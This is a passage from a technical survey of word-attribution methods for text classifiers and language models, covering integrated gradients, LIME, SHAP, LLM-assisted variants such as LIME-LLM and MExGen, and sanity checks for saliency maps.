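The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad needs one such pair for every noisy copy, and integrated gradients one for every step. Ding and Koehn used 30 copies for SmoothGrad and 100 steps for integrated gradients, so the methods took 30 and 100 times as many passes as the plain gradient.

The passes don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can process many of them together. Aghababaei and colleagues needed 0.45 seconds per short tweet for 300 steps. Large generative models leave less memory for running passes together.

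### Large generative models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) applied integrated gradients to versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To save memory, they used only 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues advised. They measured how the models' predictions changed when high-scoring words were more likely to stay in the input, and when they were more likely to be removed. On both measures and both models, the average result for integrated gradients was within 0.015 of that for the plain gradient, so computing 16 times as many gradients brought almost no benefit in this test.

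The lack of a good reference input may be part of the reason. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, models that generate text from left to right are not trained to treat zeros or padding as missing words, and they have no trained mask token to use instead.

Diffusion language models do learn an embedding for a missing word during training, because they start with a masked text and fill it in over many steps. The same paper therefore uses this mask embedding as the reference input for its own diffusion model.

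In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) studied a fairly small diffusion model adapted from GPT-2. They masked the prompt, kept the words generated so far, and applied integrated gradients to the representations at different layers and stages of generation. In one task, the model had to say whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it answered "yes" too often. They tested whether "yes" and "no" answers drew on the prompt at different depths, but the scores for both centred just above layer 7 of 24. In a second task, which required chains of reasoning, the scores for correct answers concentrated on the facts that led to the answer. Aswal and Hudelot recommend using the method as a first check because it takes less compute than experiments that change the model's internal vectors directly.

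Even with a suitable reference input, it can be unclear what the scores mean for a generative model. Nguyen gives the example of a model translating a sentence about a black dog into French. When the model has written "Le chien est" and is about to add "noir", integrated gradients assigns most of the score to those three French words. They help predict that an adjective like "noir" comes next, but its meaning comes from the English word "black".

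## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs for many shortened versions of a text. Each word's score is its weight in that sum.

LIME deletes whole words instead of slightly adjusting their embeddings, so it is less affected by saturation, which can leave a decisive word with a gradient near zero. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that saturation makes gradients especially hard to interpret when a model is confident.

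### The algorithm for text

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film was dull and the ending was worse" as negative. The review has seven different words, since "the" and "was" appear twice. LIME represents it as a list of seven ones, where 1 means a word is present and 0 means it is absent. Only the explanation uses this list. The classifier may split the text into word pieces and work with embeddings, but LIME still scores whole words.

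The software then makes shortened copies of the review, 5,000 by default. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard LIME package does this. For each copy, the package picks a number from one to seven, all equally likely, then picks that many different words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. Deleting "the" and "dull" leaves "film was and ending was worse", which has the code (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1).

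The classifier returns a probability for "negative" for each copy. Many of the copies are broken English, and *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the classifier's predictions for them unreliable.

LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The weight comes from a formula called a kernel:

$$\Pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

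Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is the shortened copy, $D$ is the distance between them, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two codes. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this distance depends only on the fraction $t$ of distinct words that are missing, and equals $1 - \sqrt{1 - t}$.

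The package's default setting corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. A copy of the text then has a weight of 0.87 with a quarter of its words removed, 0.50 with half removed, 0.14 with three quarters removed, and 0.0003 with all of them removed. So the "local" in LIME's name covers quite a wide area, since a review missing half its words still counts half as much as the full review.

The last step is to find the surrogate model that best matches the classifier on these weighted copies. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the general objective as

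$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's probability, $G$ is the set of surrogates under consideration, and $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate that LIME returns as the explanation. The first term measures how badly the surrogate $g$ imitates the classifier near the original text:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) = \sum_{z} \Pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

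For each copy $z$, with code $z'$, the first term takes the difference between the two predictions, squares it and multiplies it by the copy's weight. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complicated surrogates, because a reader learns little from a sum with hundreds of weights. For text, the penalty is infinite if the surrogate uses more than $K$ words and zero otherwise, so the user in effect limits the length of the explanation by choosing $K$.

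Finding the best $K$ words would mean trying every combination, and a text with 100 different words has more than a billion combinations of six. Ribeiro and colleagues used a shortcut based on Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. A strong penalty makes every weight zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until $K$ words have nonzero weights. Lasso also shrinks the weights of the words it keeps, so LIME discards those weights and fits new ones by ordinary least squares, using only the chosen words.

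The package has since replaced this procedure. According to its documentation, LIME now adds the most useful words one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. For longer explanations, it fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. It gets the final weights from ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that this penalty has little effect with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

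For a model like BERT, a more important setting is whether LIME scores a repeated word once or separately at each position. The default is a single score. The documentation reserves separate scores for classifiers that use word order, as BERT does. With separate scores, LIME replaces a missing word with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" instead of closing the gap.

### What LIME needs from the model

The user gives LIME a function that takes a list of texts and returns the probability of each label for each text. LIME does not need the model's weights or gradients, or any information about what kind of model it is, so it works on models without useful gradients, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It can also explain predictions from a model on another company's servers, provided the service returns probabilities.

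Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that explaining a model without relying on its internals has practical advantages. A team can replace its model without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and can compare very different models in the same terms. They also concede that some legal or ethical settings may require an exact explanation, which a surrogate cannot give.

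LIME's main drawback is computing time, because the model has to process every shortened copy. In 2016, a laptop took about three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes. LIME's default of 5,000 forward passes takes a lot of computation on a large language model, whereas integrated gradients usually needs at most 300 forward and backward passes.

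### The example of "not bad"

LIME's surrogate adds up separate contributions from the words, so it leaves out interactions between them. For example, a model might give the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, but give 0.4 to "not" alone, 0.2 to "bad" alone and 0.5 to an empty text.

If all four texts have equal weight, the least-squares score for a word is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "not", this is

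$$\frac{0.8 + 0.4}{2} - \frac{0.2 + 0.5}{2} = 0.25$$

and for "bad" it is

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2}{2} - \frac{0.4 + 0.5}{2} = 0.05$$

The best constant to add is 0.325. If the kernel gives the empty text no weight, the surrogate has only three probabilities to match and three numbers to adjust, so it can match them exactly. The scores become 0.6 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", with a constant of −0.2.

| Text | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, empty text ignored |
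|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.325 | −0.2 |

With equal weights, each of the surrogate's predictions is off by 0.175. Without the empty text, the surrogate matches the model exactly on the other three texts, but it gives the empty text an impossible probability of −0.2. The score for "bad" is then eight times as high as with equal weights, although the model is the same. LIME's default kernel would give almost exactly this second result if each text appeared once in the sample. The package does not draw the four texts equally often, however, which would change the scores again.

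Neither set of scores can express how the two words work together. Adding "not" to "bad" raises the probability by 0.6, but adding "not" to an empty text lowers it by 0.1. A sum has to give "not" the same effect in both cases. An exact formula for the model needs a term for the combination:

$$P(\text{positive}) = 0.5 - 0.1\,n - 0.3\,b + 0.7\,nb$$

Here $n$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for "bad". Each word on its own makes a positive label less likely, but the pair makes it much more likely. Someone who saw only the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 could easily conclude that the model treats "bad" as praise. The scores correctly predict the effect of deleting either word from "not bad", but they would mislead anyone trying to predict how the model treats "bad" in other reviews.

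The LIME package returns a measure of fit called $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. In this example, the surrogate with equal weights has an $R^2$ of 0.35, a clear sign that it leaves something out. The surrogate that ignores the empty text has an $R^2$ of 1, even though it leaves out the same interaction. A good local fit therefore doesn't show that the words act independently.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. When they used LIME to explain why an LSTM classified "This is not bad." as positive, both "not" and "bad" got positive scores. They explained that only the combination of the two words was responsible for the prediction, and that the surrogate does not model interactions explicitly. A reader can easily recognise this in a four-word sentence, but in a long review they could not tell from the scores which words belong together.

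More recent work adds terms for combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which additive methods assign "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. A review of 100 different words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to give each its own term. Usually only a few combinations matter, so SPEX chooses which words to hide in a way that helps find them. On long inputs, its surrogates reproduced language models' outputs up to 20 percent better than additive ones. *ProxySPEX* (2025) produced equally faithful explanations with only about a tenth as many model runs, using the fact that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it often matter too.

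### Choosing explanations to represent the whole model

Each explanation covers one prediction, and reading thousands of them would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed submodular pick, which chooses a small number of explanations that together cover the words the model relies on most. The user decides how many to read, called the budget, $B$.

LIME first explains every text in a collection. The results go into a table with a row for each text and a column for each word, where entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the score for word $j$ in text $i$. Each word then gets an overall importance:

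$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

A word that matters in many texts gets a high value. The coverage of a set of explanations $V$ is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of them:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\big]\; I_j$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a word counts only once even if several of the chosen explanations contain it.

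For example, suppose LIME explains four reviews with two words each, and every score is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Review | Words in the explanation |
|---|---|
| A | dull, plot |
| B | dull, acting |
| C | dull, plot |
| D | funny, warm |

"Dull" appears three times, so its importance is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. "Plot" appears twice and gets 1.41, and the other words get 1 each. Review A has a coverage of 3.14, tied with C for the highest, so the procedure can start with A. C would then add nothing, B would add only 1 for "acting", and D would add 2, so the procedure picks D, although its words are rarer. Together, A and D cover four of the five words.

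Finding the best possible set of explanations is too slow for large collections. Adding the explanation that increases coverage most at each step is fast, and always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee depends on coverage being submodular, which means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a set than it would to a smaller set within it.

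The procedure still needs many explanations to choose from. By default, the LIME package explains 1,000 texts and returns five of the explanations. At 5,000 samples per text, the model has to process five million shortened texts.

Coverage also ignores whether a score is positive or negative. If "bad" counts against a positive label in most reviews but for it in "not bad", one explanation covers the word, and showing the other use adds no coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that local explanations can be inconsistent, because a flexible model may use the same word differently depending on the rest of the text.

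### Tests with simulated users

To test whether LIME finds the words a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees, whose workings they could inspect. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and each model relied on at most ten words for any review. They then checked what share of those words appeared in a ten-word LIME explanation. This share, called recall, was above 90 percent for both types of model on both sets of reviews.

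One method compared with LIME was a greedy procedure that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect a word that matters only when others are also missing.

This test is valuable because the right answers were known, but recall measures only whether the explanation includes the right words. If a tree used four words, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still have perfect recall. The models also based their predictions only on which words a review contained, which is how LIME itself represents a text. High recall on such models is not evidence that LIME would do as well on BERT, which also uses word order and context.

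Mardaoui and Garreau later supported the result with proofs for similarly simple models. For a linear model, LIME's score for a word is approximately the model's weight for that word multiplied by the word's value in the text. For simple decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large scores. The proofs assume many samples and leave out the step that selects $K$ words.

Two further tests used simulated users. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked a quarter of the words as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it, and the simulated user had to judge from the explanation alone whether to trust each prediction. LIME beat all three alternatives for four types of classifier on both sets of reviews.

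The other test involved choosing between two models. They added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10 percent of the reviews in one class and 20 percent in the other, so a model could learn to rely on it. In the test data, each appeared in 10 percent of both classes, so it no longer helped to predict the class. They then looked for pairs of random forests that scored within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the validation data but at least 5 points apart on the test data. The validation scores did not show which model was better, but LIME's explanations often did, especially when submodular pick selected which ones to show. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial word on sight, whereas real users would have to notice for themselves that a word should not matter.

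### Crowd workers and the newsgroup classifier

The experiments with people used the classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism by relying on words such as "Posting". This flaw arose naturally from the data. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) also found it in a random forest. The test posts contained the same accidental pattern as the training posts, so a high test score did not rule out the problem. Removing the message headers did not fix it, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters, such as "Keith".

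Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject to measure how well the classifier worked outside its original dataset. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier did only slightly better on the web pages than guessing, which would be right half the time. Someone choosing between the classifiers by test accuracy would have wrongly picked the original.

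Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. For six posts, they saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side, with up to six words in each explanation. One hundred people took part in each version of the experiment. They were good at identifying the better classifier with either LIME or the greedy method, but did better with LIME. They also did considerably better when submodular pick chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

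The result shows that people can use word scores to spot a problem that doesn't show up in the accuracy figures. But the task favoured LIME. The workers knew they were choosing between two classifiers, and the classifiers differed in their use of words that an ordinary reader would find suspicious. It would be harder to judge a single model that relied too heavily on a sensible-looking word.

A second experiment asked workers to repair the original classifier. Ten people each saw explanations for ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each person. Five new people then repeated the task for each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced fifty more, and another five did so for each of those fifty, which produced 250. The workers never saw the web pages,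 but accuracy on those pages improved.

Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, or just under 11 minutes for all three rounds. With submodular pick, each sequence of three workers removed about 200 words, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random, and the repaired classifiers were more accurate. The workers needed no technical training, and they largely agreed on what to remove. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

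The experiment compared two ways of choosing posts, both with LIME's explanations. It did not include people who removed suspicious words from an ordinary vocabulary list, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from LIME and how much from common sense. An earlier study cited by Ribeiro and colleagues gives some evidence that the explanations helped. In that study, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset without noticing its serious problems.

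### Huskies and wolves

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

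Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. The students had all taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which for images highlight patches instead of words, and answered the same questions again.

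| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent evaluators read the students' reasoning to decide who had mentioned snow. The students were much more certain about the role of snow after they saw the explanations.

The change was large, but the study had no control group. All the students answered the questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME. Nearly half had already suspected it from the ten pictures. The students also knew from their courses that models can learn accidental patterns, and snow is easy to recognise once an explanation highlights it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small.

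In both the newsgroup and the husky experiments, the researchers knew what was wrong with the model before they showed anyone the explanations, so they could choose examples in which the flaw was visible, such as the husky in snow. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong may never look at such an example. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested other explanation methods on image models with 200 people. Participants who were not warned of a possible flaw did not conclusively reject the flawed models with any of these methods.

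## Where LIME explanations go wrong, and later versions

LIME chooses at random which words to delete. Two runs on the same text and model therefore fit their surrogates to different shortened copies and may give different scores.

### Different runs, different words

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a simple classifier to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, and it was right on 92 percent of test posts. When they ran LIME 100 times on one post, the top three words were always "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". But when they asked for six words to explain a post from the Christianity and atheism groups, the words could change from run to run, and many were uninformative. Someone who runs LIME only once can't tell whether another run would give different words.

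Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how the number of samples, or shortened copies of a text, affects LIME's explanations. They explained predictions by BERT and two related models using 1,000 to 7,000 samples, and compared the results with explanations that used the default of 5,000. The explanations were on average only 71.5 percent similar for film reviews, and 82 and 84 percent similar for two other collections of texts. Explanations of longer texts were less stable, and adding samples helped less as their number grew.

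Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values if it takes enough samples. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples their proof requires. That number also grows with the ninth power of the number of different words, so a text with twice as many different words requires roughly 512 times as many samples. These are worst-case requirements. In their experiments, 5,000 samples gave scores close to the predicted values for texts with 29 and 35 different words.

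Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) point out in *S-LIME* that it is hard to know in advance how many samples a particular text needs. Their method keeps adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the result is stable, which can take much longer. Fixing the random seed is easier and makes LIME give the same answer every time, but it only hides the variation.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found a more specific cause in LIME's version for images. With its default settings, a copy of the picture missing one of 20 regions gets a weight of about one ten-millionth, and nearly all the random copies are missing far more. The copies have so little influence that the penalty on large scores pushes all the scores towards zero. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the overlap between the top 20 regions from different runs was only about 0.4, where 1 means the regions were the same.

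GLIME mostly draws copies close to the original and gives them all equal weight. One version converges to the same scores as LIME but needed only 200 to 400 samples to become stable. Instability should be less of a problem for text, because LIME's default text kernel gives distant copies far more weight. On 100 film reviews, this version was still more stable than LIME, especially with narrow kernels.

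### What the scores converge to

Taking more samples removes the randomness, but the values that the scores settle on still depend on LIME's settings. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out these values for some simple models. For a linear model and a very wide kernel, the score of word $j$ is

$$\text{score}_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the model's weight for the word and $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. The word contributes $\lambda_j\phi_j$ to the model's output, so LIME overstates its contribution by about a third. This happens because TF-IDF scales the values in each text to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The ranking of words is still correct because the factor is the same for every word.

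Another of their models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them doesn't change the output, so a method that deletes one word at a time would give all three a score of zero. With a wide kernel and a long review, the formulas for LIME give "food" about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. The higher score for "food" makes sense because that word is enough by itself.

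Narrowing the kernel can change the sign of a word's LIME score. In one example, the word "came" had a negative score at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive score at widths above 0.2, including the default of 0.25. A saliency map would therefore show the word as evidence for or against the label depending on a setting that most readers never see. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width.

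Zhang and colleagues used artificial numerical data to show how this choice can change an explanation. Three features determined which region an example belonged to, and in some regions a different three determined its label. In one such region, LIME's default sampling identified the features that separated the regions. When they drew samples ten times closer to the example, LIME identified the features that determined its label. Both results are informative, but only the second explains the individual prediction. Researchers were still discussing how to set the kernel width when *Green LIME* (2025) appeared.

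### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, derives its weights from three conditions, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The scores plus a constant must add up to the model's output for the text. A word missing from the text must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination with other words, its score must not fall.

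The Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet all three conditions. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. If words are added one at a time to an empty text, each word changes the model's output by some amount. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order.

In the example with "food", the three words that matter can be added in six orders. Adding "food" raises the output from 0 to 1 unless it comes last, which happens in two orders, so its score is 4/6, or roughly 0.67. "About" raises the output only when it comes after "everything" and before "food", which happens in one order, so its score is 1/6, or roughly 0.17. "Everything" gets the same score by the same reasoning. The three scores add up to 1, the exact change in output, while LIME's scores of roughly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 1.1.

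Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted regression like LIME's also produces the Shapley values, provided it has no penalty for complexity and uses a particular kernel. For a text of $M$ different words, a copy that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The full text and the empty text have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model on both. The table compares the two kernels for a text of 20 words.

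| Words kept | LIME's default weight | SHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.995 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

LIME gives almost no weight to a copy of the text with only one word left, but SHAP gives it as much weight as a copy with only one word missing. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) explains that copies with few words left are important to SHAP because they isolate the effects of those words.

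SHAP doesn't solve LIME's other problems. A 20-word text has more than a million possible copies with words removed, so software usually has to sample them, which brings back the randomness. SHAP also relies more than LIME on copies with very few words, which look the least like normal text. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular despite its instability partly because it is faster than exact SHAP.

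### Broken sentences

LIME might shorten "The movie was bad" to "movie bad" and run the classifier on the result. The classifier's training data included little or no text like this, so its output may not reflect how it classifies ordinary sentences.

The gaps can be filled with other words, as has been tried with Anchors, a related method that looks for a few words that are enough to determine a prediction. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) reports that using BERT for this made Anchors ten times slower without significantly improving its explanations, and that many of the resulting sentences were still meaningless.

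Newer language models write much better replacements. In LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 20 versions of each text. For each version, the software decides which words to keep, and Claude fills in the rest. Claude tries to preserve the classifier's label in half the versions and change it in the other half. To change the label, it might replace "terrible" with "great", and its instructions forbid near-synonyms such as "poor". The classifier then labels all the versions, and LIME-LLM fits a weighted sum as usual.

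The method was tested on BERT classifiers for three tasks, with 50 texts each. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled by sentiment, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains sentences labelled by whether they are grammatically acceptable. The CoLA test used only unacceptable sentences. People had marked the words that justified each label. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5.

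| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's improvements over standard LIME are 34, 87 and 135 percent, but the two largest are misleading because LIME did worse than chance on those tasks. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Mihaila and colleagues argue that broken sentences provide no signal for judging grammar, but an absence of signal would give a result near 0.5, not 0.255, so something must have systematically pushed the marked words towards the bottom of the ranking. They also list LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, whereas the text package's default is 25 in its own units, so they may not have run LIME with its usual settings.

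LIME-LLM has only a small advantage over integrated gradients, which is the more informative comparison. On SST-2, the advantage also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, LIME-LLM scored 0.578, well below integrated gradients.

ROC-AUC measures plausibility here, since it compares the scores with people's choices, not with the classifier's behaviour. This may favour LIME-LLM. A language model asked to reverse a review's sentiment will naturally change the words people consider important, and the method deliberately targets such words. The explanation could then partly reflect how the language model processes the text. The scores also measure something slightly different from LIME's, because replacing "terrible" with "great" has a different effect from deleting it.

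### Plausibility and model size

A better classifier does not necessarily have more plausible explanations. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) compared four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, with 22 to 304 million parameters. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and answering commonsense questions with five options. For 100 examples of each task, they measured plausibility by comparing LIME's top words with words people had highlighted, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one.

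On the sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 92.0 percent for the smallest model to 93.2 percent for the largest, while the overlap fell from 0.28 to 0.26. On the questions, accuracy rose from 33.1 to 37.8 percent and the overlap stayed at 0.23. Heyen and colleagues took this as a sign that LIME's explanations do not match what the models do internally. That is possible, but the larger models may instead have improved by using words that people would not highlight. Measuring overlap with human choices can't show which is true.

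In one study, removing LIME's top words changed the largest model's predictions the most on all three datasets, which would suggest that LIME explained this model more faithfully than the smaller ones. However, the researchers doubted this measure for unrelated sentence pairs, because such a pair often remains unrelated after losing its important words. The largest model was small by today's standards, and the researchers could not afford to test models with billions of parameters.

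### Long inputs and generated text

LIME is slow on BERT. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PFLex*, measured about 5 seconds for a 10-word sentence and 41 seconds for a 30-word one. They trained a small network to predict LIME's scores directly from BERT's representations in about half a second. Its agreement with LIME was above 90 percent for the most important tenth of the words, but only about 60 percent for all words. A network trained this way also learns to reproduce LIME's mistakes.

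Large generative models make the problem worse, because each run takes more computation and the input may be a whole article. They also produce text, whereas LIME requires a numerical output. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, which adapts LIME and SHAP to explain summaries and answers based on a supplied text.

MExGen first turns the output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, it measures how likely the model would be to write its original output after losing part of the input:

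$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the shortened input, $y$ is the original output, $\ell$ is its length in word pieces, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of pieces before piece $t$. If the model returns only text, MExGen instead measures how similar the new output is to the original. In one example, the model answers from a short biography that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston". Without the sentence about Houston, the output is that the answer is not in the text, and the similarity is 0.01. If the biography stops after "Born and raised in Houston", the answer stays the same and the similarity is 1. If "and raised" is missing as well, the answer is only that she was born in Houston, and the similarity is 0.4.

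To handle long inputs, MExGen starts with large units such as sentences and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, uses about 5 or 10 samples per unit and removes only a few units at a time. Suppose an article has 20 sentences of 25 words each. At 10 samples per unit, scoring all 500 words would take 5,000 model runs, while scoring the 20 sentences takes 200. If MExGen then splits the top three sentences into words, scoring the resulting 75 words and the 17 whole sentences takes another 920 runs, for a total of 1,120.

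MExGen still creates unnatural inputs because it deletes text, but an article missing a whole sentence usually reads better than a sentence missing half its words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the explanations by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20 percent of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. C-LIME did better than an existing version of SHAP for long texts in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, C-LIME scored 56.4 and the SHAP version scored 38.5. They could compare C-LIME directly with standard LIME in only one case, using the same units and number of runs, and C-LIME was clearly better.

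Removing one unit at a time, without any regression, scored at most 2.5 points below C-LIME, so much of the improvement over SHAP probably came from dividing the text into sensible units. C-LIME also did better than asking a model to rank the parts of the input, though the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3's summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles (14.1 against 13.5).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of summaries to 88 people who worked with language models. Of these, 57 percent thought that the explanations based on text similarity better showed how the model had produced the summary, and 35 percent chose those based on the model's own probabilities. In the automated tests, the probabilities had been more reliable. The researchers acknowledge that the study measured how faithful the explanations seemed to people, which may differ from how faithful they were.

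## Testing whether word scores match what the model does

Different methods can give very different scores for the same prediction. In the film review mentioned earlier, Bastings and colleagues found that the name "Eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length, a middling one by integrated gradients and the lowest by LIME. In a similar example from Ding and Koehn, a language model continued "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with "are", and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients each gave the words different scores.

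Such conflicts can be common. In one test on BERT, described below, gradient length gave the top score to a particular word in 99 percent of short reviews, while the dot product did so in 29 percent. The two methods must have chosen different top words in at least 70 percent of the reviews.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, and the methods partly measure different things. Researchers have therefore had to look for indirect tests.

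### Randomizing the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if someone destroys that knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for image networks.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled. This network memorised the labels well enough to get more than 95 percent of the training images right, but it could only guess on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't be showing how the trained network connects images to labels.

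Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp failed. It sets negative gradients to zero at certain points on the way back through the network, which makes its maps look cleaner. These maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized, as did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. Both methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

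After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, a bird in a photograph was still recognisable in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its difference from the reference input, so the picture itself shows through. But the signs of the scores no longer matched, and when the researchers took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

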